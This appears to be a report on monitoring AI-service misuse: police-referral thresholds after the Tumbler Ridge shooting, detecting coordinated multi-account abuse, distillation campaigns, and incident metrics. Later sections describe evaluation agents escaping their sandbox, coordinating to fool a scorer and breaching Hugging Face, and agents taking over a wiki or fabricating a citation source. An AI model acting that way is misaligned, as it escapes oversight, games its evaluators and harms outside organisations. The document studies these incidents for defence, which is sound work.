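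Xiaohongshu also adapted SIRF to review frozen accounts and reports about 70% fewer wrongful penalties. In a randomized experiment, users in the group with SIRF's releases were roughly a tenth more active each week. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that SIRF recovers valuable users whom the old policy had wrongly frozen. The increase is weak evidence that those users were innocent, because a scammer who gets an account back will also be more active. Wu and colleagues don't publish absolute volumes, exact thresholds or confidence intervals for the live system.

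### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure of an escalation process came at its last stage, the decision whether to contact the police. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and, according to Mint's account of the Journal's later reporting, argued for alerting the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Van Rootselaar later got around the ban with a second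 account.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and wounded 25 others before killing herself. Two days later, OpenAI asked the provincial government for a contact at the RCMP, Canada's national police force. *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (Global News, 2026) reports a statement by the province that OpenAI had not told any member of government that it might hold evidence. *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (Narcity) reports that OpenAI later promised to set up a direct contact with the RCMP.

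OpenAI said on 26 February that it would have referred the case to the police under its revised policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not having done so. The victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, and British Columbia filed its own in San Francisco on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province alleges OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and its leaders refused. No court had tested the allegations when Weichel wrote. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI also argued in November that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats.

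The lawsuits will probably reveal what the reviewers saw. On 3 December, a federal judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered the parties to publish nearly complete versions of the complaints on 8 December and then propose redactions for the full chat logs. OpenAI is separately challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without the chats, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI misapplied its threshold or the threshold itself was bad.

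The Tumbler Ridge case would have looked like a success on a dashboard that tracked cases only as far as account actions, because the software flagged a real danger, people reviewed it, and the company banned the user. Two other measures might have shown a problem: the number of banned users who return on new accounts, and the number of times managers overrule a reviewer's recommendation to contact the police. If the province's allegation is right, the case would have appeared in both.

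### The threshold for reporting to police

Before the shooting, OpenAI's staff had been arguing about when to report users to the authorities. Mint describes a summer 2025 meeting at which employees from several departments discussed about ten cases. Investigators wanted to make such reports far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, wanted more privacy for users.

One of the ten was a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. In another case, OpenAI did contact the police about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

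One reason to lower the threshold for reporting users to the police is that a person planning an attack may never tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how or when, so a rule that requires these details will miss real plans. The police can add information that the company doesn't have, such as earlier calls to a home or a record of guns there. Banning the user doesn't provide that information, and the user can open another account. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

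That claim is hard to assess. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions earlier police dealings with the shooter's family over mental health and firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have led the police to connect the chats with what they already knew, or they might have responded as they had before.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose a service's specialists find 2,000 worrying accounts a year, and the owners of four will attack someone. If the specialists refer the 30 most alarming accounts, they might include one of the four. Referring all 2,000 would include all four, but also 1,996 people who would have hurt nobody. OpenAI told the Journal that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The police would also have the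 company's problem of too many cases to review, with only one attacker in every 500 referrals.

A lower threshold may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts at all. OpenAI had a similar concern about suicidal users. According to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*, the company's policy in September 2025 was to direct these users to crisis services and not refer them to the police, to protect their privacy.

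The public knows about Tumbler Ridge only because it ended in an attack, so although the case is a strong reason to re-examine the old threshold, it is a poor basis for setting a new one. The right comparison would include cases like the one in Texas, where the company stayed silent and apparently nothing happened. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, made a similar point when he warned that "hard cases make bad laws".

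The decision currently rests with the company. Canadian privacy law allows firms to disclose personal information when they believe there is a risk of significant harm but doesn't require it, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. British Columbia Premier David Eby has called for a national threshold, according to Fortune. At a British public inquiry in November 2026, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, said that experts on its legal team make the judgement calls. That account comes from Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregator's article that gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong.

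OpenAI has changed how it applies its referral criteria more than how it words them. In its April 2026 post, it still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, but adds that a case can qualify even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing. This change addresses the strongest argument for a lower threshold without requiring OpenAI to report everyone who role-plays violence. Whether it works depends on how many of the additional referrals concern real dangers, which OpenAI hasn't published.

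### OpenAI's referral counts

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a total of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. The Journal's sources had put the earlier number at roughly 15 to 30 a year. At the new pace, OpenAI would make about 800 a year, between 27 and 53 times as many.

OpenAI loosened its criteria between the two periods, and that alone could explain the rise, so it doesn't show that dangerous conversations have become 27 times as common. If its specialists investigated 400 cases a quarter in both periods, the old figure of about 4 to 8 referrals a quarter would be 1% to 2% of cases, and the new figure would be 50%. The number of dangerous users could have stayed the same or fallen. More users, better detection and greater caution after the lawsuits could also have contributed to the rise.

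Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of users or conversations. OpenAI also didn't break the total down by country or kind of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests. If OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, as NPR assumed, 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million users. That rate makes the total look tiny, but neither figure shows whether OpenAI refers the right people.

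It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as one police referral. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and that the count includes supplements to earlier reports. If OpenAI counts police referrals the same way, 200 referrals could concern far fewer than 200 people.

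OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and cites two news reports. One concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the case also shows how seriously a referral can affect someone before a court has decided anything. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 are too few to show how often referrals are justified.

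OpenAI could separate the effect of its new criteria from other changes by having its specialists apply the old criteria to a random sample of the new cases and record which ones they would have referred. Engineers test a shadow policy in the same way. If the old criteria would have produced 10 referrals in the quarter, most of the rise came from the change in policy. If they would have produced 150, OpenAI is finding many more cases that meet even the old, stricter standard.

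### The Community Safety Report

In the October post, OpenAI also promises a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, the report will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to potential violence, describe new safeguards and policy changes, and include anonymized examples and "relevant data to support these findings". OpenAI doesn't list the metrics it will publish. It hasn't committed to reporting bans or referrals by country, for example, so the report could repeat the total of 200 without adding context.

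*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) also describes new steps in OpenAI's escalation process. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for paused accounts.

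These steps give OpenAI options between doing nothing and calling the police, but they will complicate the first report. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the new limits within weeks of the post, near the end of the period the report covers. If ChatGPT ends a violent conversation early, reviewers have less text to help them judge whether the threat is credible, so referrals could fall even if the danger doesn't. Monthly figures, with the date of each change marked, would show such a shift. The most useful would be the number of users whose cases reached specialists, the number referred, and the number the police considered a real threat after investigating.

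## Detecting attacks spread over many accounts

A reviewer of an escalated case usually reads the history of one account. Some abuse doesn't show up there because it consists of requests that the policy allows, sent from many accounts. For example, asking a model for search keywords about mattresses is harmless, but if several hundred automated accounts do it all day to fill the web with spam, the requests together violate the policy.

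A harmful task can also look harmless when split into pieces. A request to list the machines on a network is routine for an administrator but is an early step in a break-in too. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities and argues that a provider can recognise such a scheme only by comparing conversations from many users.

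Sometimes the harm is not visible in the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the matches, although the apps were advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

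A more accurate filter wouldn't solve this problem, because even one that judged each request correctly in isolation would pass the mattress keywords. Its recall could be 100% while the campaign continued. Random audits would find nothing, and the catch rate on test prompts would stay the same. The company has to look for evidence in groups of requests and accounts.

### Linking signals

Five kinds of evidence can link accounts, and all of them have innocent explanations:

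| Signal | What analysts look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared template | the same wording with a few details changed | an app, a course or a popular prompt collection |
| Similar meaning | the same task in different words | an exam, a holiday or a news story |
| Timing | accounts that start, stop or change subject together | office hours or scheduled software |
| Payment and network data | the same card, internet address or hosting service | an employer, a family or a university |
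| Accumulated flags | many weak warnings on one account or group | heavy use, or a job that involves sensitive subjects |

Similarity to denied requests is an especially useful signal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of these requests, which strongly suggest that someone is refining a jailbreak. It also recommends tracking sudden changes in a session's purpose, such as a move from general questions to sensitive data. Both signals can mislead. For example, a nurse whose question the filter wrongly blocked will probably rephrase it.

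Analysts should compare an account's total flags with the number of requests it sends. At the invented service, an average account sends ten requests a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless account with that usage collects an average of 0.3 false flags in 30 days. Five flags would look suspicious on such an account, though about 16 in a million would reach five by chance. An honest user who sends 200 requests a day would collect about six in the same period.

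Combining signals helps most when they don't share a cause. Suppose an employer buys 400 accounts and gives its staff a standard prompt. The accounts would match on template, meaning, timing, payment and network, all for the same innocent reason.

### How Clio groups conversations

To find similar requests in different words, a company needs software that compares meaning. Anthropic's Clio, which the company also uses to look for mistakes in its classifiers, does this in five steps, according to Tamkin and colleagues:

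1. **Summaries.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. **Embeddings.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Groups.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centre points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both operations until the groups settle.
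4. **Labels.** A language model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Hierarchy.** Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from "Writing assistance" and work down to a group about dark comedy.

Analysts see the groups as a tree or a map and can colour them by size, growth or classifier score. Grouping 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so grouping a million a day would cost roughly $490 a day.

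Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it would group a campaign's conversations together, because the test measured how well it identified broad subjects, not common authorship.

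For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps small groups that its ordinary usage studies discard, and authorised staff can trace a group back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of coordinated abuse:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the usage policy, but investigators concluded that the accounts were acting together, which the policy forbids.
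- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind, and it removed these because they were coordinated.
- Several accounts produced a large amount of traffic that suggested policy violations. On investigation, their owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues date the search-engine network to late September 2024. Some campaigns used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, which supports the case for comparing meaning. The descriptions don't include the number of accounts or how many suspicious groups turned out to be harmless, so they show that Clio can find coordinated abuse but not how often it raises a false alarm.

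Clio can't find rare events. K-means puts every conversation in some group, even one that resembles no other. If a million conversations fall into 5,000 groups, the average group has 200 members. A campaign of five conversations would make up 2.5% of a group that size, and the group's label would probably describe the other 195. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a pattern is absent.

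A group of conversations about a forbidden subject can include people who did nothing wrong, so Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone. A small number of authorised staff review the conversations first.

### Twelve flags in 400 accounts

An example shows why that rule is sensible. The invented service's judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Suppose 400 accounts each send one request built on the same template, and the judge flags 12 of them. If the requests were harmless and the judge's mistakes were independent, it would flag 0.4 on average, and the chance of 12 or more flags would be about 1 in 50 trillion.

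The more groups the service tests, the more unlikely results it will see by chance. For the next table, we assume that it checks 5,000 harmless groups of this size every day. An account can belong to several groups.

| Flags in the group | Chance for one harmless group | Harmless groups per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.8% | 39 |
| 4 or more | 0.08% | 4 |
| 6 or more | 0.0004% | 0.02, or one every 7 weeks |
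| 12 or more | 1 in 50 trillion | one every 26 million years |

When thousands of groups of accounts are tested, some will reach three or four flags by chance every day, so an alarm at that level would waste reviewers' time. But 12 flags in one group is far more than chance would produce, even across that many tests.

More likely, the judge's mistakes are not independent. Suppose the template comes from a fraud-awareness course in which trainees ask for a fake bank message and then mark the warning signs. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of requests with this wording, the result that looked like a 1-in-50-trillion event is what the company should expect, 12 flags in 400 requests.

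A few such templates are enough to fill the queue. If 1% of the 5,000 groups have a false-positive rate of 3%, about 27 of them will reach 12 flags on a typical day. The judge's average false-positive rate is still 0.1% if its rate on the other groups is about 0.07%. If two real campaigns also reach 12 flags, only 2 of the 29 alarms will be correct.

Reviewers can usually tell whether the template breaks the rules by reading the 12 flagged requests and a random sample of the other 388. If it does, most of the unflagged requests will be violations too, whereas the flagged requests from a harmless template will look much like the rest. Reading 30 requests at a minute each takes half an hour. When each request looks harmless on its own, reviewers also need evidence from outside the text, such as signs that one person created all 400 accounts in an afternoon.

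Suspending all 400 accounts by mistake would affect twice as many accounts as the service suspends on a normal day. After reviewers have cleared a template, the service can compare it with that template's own history instead of the average for all traffic, so that 12 flags would be normal but 30 would be worth checking.

Anthropic encountered a template with both forbidden and ordinary uses. One person in Kenya used it with Claude to write batches of exactly 50 political posts that were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found that the same person had used the template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Disguising promotional posts as spontaneous is also dishonest, but a detector that recognised only the template could not have distinguished the political campaign from the marketing.

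### What providers have found by pooling records

The largest published cases concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges:

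| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so they stood out only as a group. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

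Anthropic explains how it linked the accounts to companies but not which signal first alerted it. It published little of the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also has an interest in the subject, as a competitor and as a supporter of the export controls that the post defends.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives much larger figures, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, an average of up to about 850 each. That rate would be suspicious even in an account viewed on its own. The increase since February doesn't measure how fast distillation is growing, because the two reports cover different campaigns and Anthropic had improved its detectors in between.

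The Alibaba case also shows that linked accounts can have more than one user. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxy services had set up such accounts to resell access. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the activity instead of banning accounts one by one.

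According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group's software split the attack into small technical tasks for Claude, each of which looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators claimed to be testing defences.

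Anthropic describes what triggered detection only as the "sustained nature of the attack", which could mean a high volume of requests, a long series of weak flags or both. Timing would have been a strong signal, since at the peak Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human operator could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) The company doesn't say how many accounts the group used.

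OpenAI's inquiry into a Russian influence campaign began with AI-generated social media posts, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it found them (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose index of countries' sovereignty favoured Russia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia.

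A filter has no reason to block a request for a short post about a research institute. OpenAI found clearer evidence on the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles it examined were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. Most of the campaign's social media posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Anthropic's September report discloses the starting point of some smaller cases:

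| Case | What investigators found | What started the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | one account that wrote posts in batches of 50 | a tip from OpenAI |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | one person who rotated through 29 accounts | internal detection, with no signal named |
| Virus research | a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from unsupported regions | a classifier's block of one grant application |

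The virus case shows that checks on single requests still help find networks. The biology classifier stopped every exchange about the application, and the company could have closed the case there. Investigators continued investigating because the work was to take place at a military institute, and they then found the platform.

### Detectors with memory

Investigations like these happen after the attack, and provider reports describe only the campaigns that someone found. Controlled tests can measure how many attacks a detector misses. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares each new request with earlier ones from other accounts while the service is running.

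Grouping all past conversations again for every request, as Clio does for a fixed sample, would be too slow. Brown and colleagues instead keep a running set of groups, each with a centre point and a short list of its most suspicious members:

1. An ordinary judge gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The detector computes an embedding and finds the group with the nearest centre. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
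3. The request joins the group, and the centre moves slightly towards it.
4. A second judge examines the request together with the group's most suspicious members if the request's own score is high, or if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set threshold.

Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The second judge runs so rarely that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

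For the test, Brown and colleagues had AI agents attempt security puzzles, with each task divided among separate accounts, and treated the puzzles as forbidden. An ordinary judge that saw one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates, though it caught nearly all attacks contained in a single conversation. They then mixed the attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. Both detectors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory:

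| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Detector | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | with memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | with memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | without memory, stricter | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | with memory, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

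Memory helped at every setting, and with it the detector caught attacks about 30% earlier. The size of the benefit is less certain because Brown and colleagues used only 50 attack tasks. The lead of about 11 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1.47% corresponds to five or six campaigns. A campaign counted as caught if the detector refused any one of its harmful requests, even a late one.

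The false-positive rates are too high for automatic blocking at the invented service. If its 10 million daily requests formed 2 million conversations, a rate of 1.47% would mean wrongly refusing about 29,000 conversations a day. Even in the harder setting, about 1% of conversations belonged to an attack, far above the service's prevalence. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory shrank as harmless traffic grew, and they didn't test a ratio near 10,000 to 1. The service could still use such a detector to choose cases for reviewers.

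Six testers who knew how the detector worked then attacked it for two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. During the test, ambiguous examples stayed in the groups' memory too long and caused false alarms, which Brown and colleagues reduced by removing duplicates and ranking the rest by how suspicious they were. The detector was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack in different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, but extra text within one conversation stopped improving detection fairly early.

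Memory within a single conversation has a smaller but consistent benefit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of tasks split into steps, once with only the latest message and once with the full history. The full history raised every model's AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, by 0.033 to 0.089. Gemma's, for example, rose from 0.909 to 0.961. The harmful requests came from the same dataset as those in the study that first reported the effect, so the result confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't establish how large it would be on other attacks.

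A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms. In the same benchmark, several detectors flagged between 15% and 57% of harmless tasks built to resemble the attacks, above the limit of 10%. Those tasks are much harder to judge than average traffic.

### What one provider can't see

A detector can use only the company's own records. Anthropic notes in its GTG-1002 report that it can see only how Claude is used. OpenAI could see the requests for posts about the Burke Institute, but the operators had not used its models for the website's articles. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. The provider of the picture-editing model would have had even less reason for suspicion than Anthropic.

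Such cases may be getting more common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly disrupted groups that appeared to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. The report covers only groups that OpenAI caught, so it can't show what share of all attackers divide their work this way.

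Providers fill some of the gaps by sharing indicators, which are details such as web domains, network addresses and account behavior that another company can look up in its own records. Anthropic says it shares them with other AI developers, cloud hosts and authorities. It published domains and app names from the dating-app case, but gave details about the app stores only to Apple and Google. Sharing worked in the Kenyan case, where OpenAI noticed that people it had banned were active again and told Anthropic, which then found the account on its own service.

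Cooperation on distillation is more organised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The companies have a commercial reason to cooperate because distillation copies their products. A ring of fake dating profiles does them much less commercial harm, so the arrangement is weak evidence that they share as much information about other kinds of abuse.

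Indicators also go out of date. Anthropic banned the operator of the virus-research platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. An old card number or email address is little help in such a case, but a description of the group's behavior may stay useful for longer.

Sharing can spread mistakes too. If the invented service wrongly suspended the 400 trainees and passed on their payment details, other companies might ban them without seeing the template that caused the false alarm. Companies should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya. They can also record how many tips each source sends and what share their own investigators confirm.

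## Incidents: time to detection, containment and reporting

An investigation into a tip or a group of flags sometimes confirms an incident. Incidents are too rare for daily rates to mean much, so a dashboard should record when each one began, when the company recognised it, when the company stopped it and when it told those affected. These times give three intervals:

- start to detection
- detection to containment
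- detection to notice

Someone has to decide when a set of alerts amounts to an incident, and waiting for proof may take too long. A workable rule for the invented service would be to open an incident if the reviewer can't rule out, within a fixed time, that a control failed or someone outside the company was affected. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in 2026, after alerts about its own software had failed to stop an attack.

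### The Hugging Face attack

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on an evaluation called ExploitGym, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

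METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

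The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What people or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | a security tool detected unusual network activity | responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
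| 5 July | an alert followed the failure of an internal software store | responders took the store offline and made repairs, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | a security tool detected unusual account activity | responders began stopping ExploitGym five and a half hours later |
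| 20 July | stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from later activity on its own systems, and responders initially saw no connection with Hugging Face. The two companies found the link when they compared records. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, although Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

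The time to detection depends on which event counts as the start. Agents first took data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before the alert. They had regained internet access on 8 July, eleven and a half days before the alert. Agents first wrote to an outside platform on 26 May, 54 days before the alert, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. The time to detection depends just as much on which date counts as detection, because the network alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

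Containment is also hard to date. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but OpenAI didn't stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. It found and shut down another copy from the same model family on 29 July. A dashboard should therefore record the first step to contain an incident and the last known activity.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it, or didn't grasp its significance, when they fixed the security holes in the software store in early July and then let the evaluations resume. An incident record with a field for the model's behavior, and links to earlier cases of the same behavior,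 might have led them to ask why agents kept attacking the store.

### Other cases in 2026

The next table compares the Hugging Face attack with other cases in which companies' own agents reached outside systems. For the Hugging Face attack, the table uses 20 July as the detection date, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

| Case | Start to detection | Detection to notice | Start to notice |
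|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public | 9 to 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI: file uploaded to support a citation | about 7 months | 114 days to the public | about 11 months |
| OpenAI: German wiki | – | – | several months to the public |
| Anthropic: three organisations | – | – | 3 to 4 months to the public |

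In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access occurred on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, so it took between 10 and 40 days to give notice, depending on the day in August it learned of the access.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI test of whether a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find a suitable source, it uploaded a file to a hosting service and then tried to cite it. The article dates the upload to October 2025, and Financial Express lists what appears to be the same case as discovered on 25 May 2026.

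The wiki case involved a dispute about what counts as an incident as well as a delay in disclosure. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German website for software developers in the spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials had known about it. The company explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had reported before, so a log limited to security incidents would have omitted it.

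Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

### Why averages mislead

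The table has only three figures for time to detection: 9 days, 44 to 74 days and about seven months. Their average of roughly three months is not representative of any of the cases.

One slow detection can dominate the average even when a company has several incidents. Suppose the invented service detects five incidents in a year, after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 days. The mean is 20 days and the median is 2. Neither figure helps much in deciding what to fix, and the dashboard can list all five times on one line.

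Undetected incidents are a more serious problem because the average leaves them out. Suppose ten incidents begin in January. The service finds five of them within two days, and a new monitor finds the other five after 180 days. The dashboard shows an average of 2 days until then and 91 days afterwards, so better monitoring makes detection look much slower. A company that never installed the new monitor would keep its 2-day average. Charts should therefore group incidents by the month they began and mark recent months as incomplete.

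If outsiders also find incidents, a company can roughly estimate how many remain hidden. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the company finds 12 incidents, outsiders find 5, and 3 of those are on both lists. The company has found three-fifths of the outsiders' incidents. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 20, and nobody has found 6 of them. The true total is probably higher, because incidents that are easy for the company to notice are usually easy for outsiders to notice too.

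Drills avoid some of these problems because the company knows when they start. A team can have an agent try to contact a forbidden address that the company controls, then time the response. But even if the company detects ten out of ten drills within an hour, the true share it would fail to detect in that time could still be as high as 26%.

### Action sequences, tool calls and destinations

A chatbot's filter examines messages. An agent can do harm without writing an objectionable message, so its dashboard also needs records of what it did:

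| Record | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | repeated attempts to get past a block, sessions that a monitor paused |
| Tool calls | tools the task didn't require, requests for higher permissions |
| Network destinations | addresses no earlier run had contacted, data sent to outside sites |
| Credentials | passwords or keys that the task didn't supply |
| Shared storage | files left by one run and read by another |
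| Monitoring coverage | share of runs that a monitor examined |

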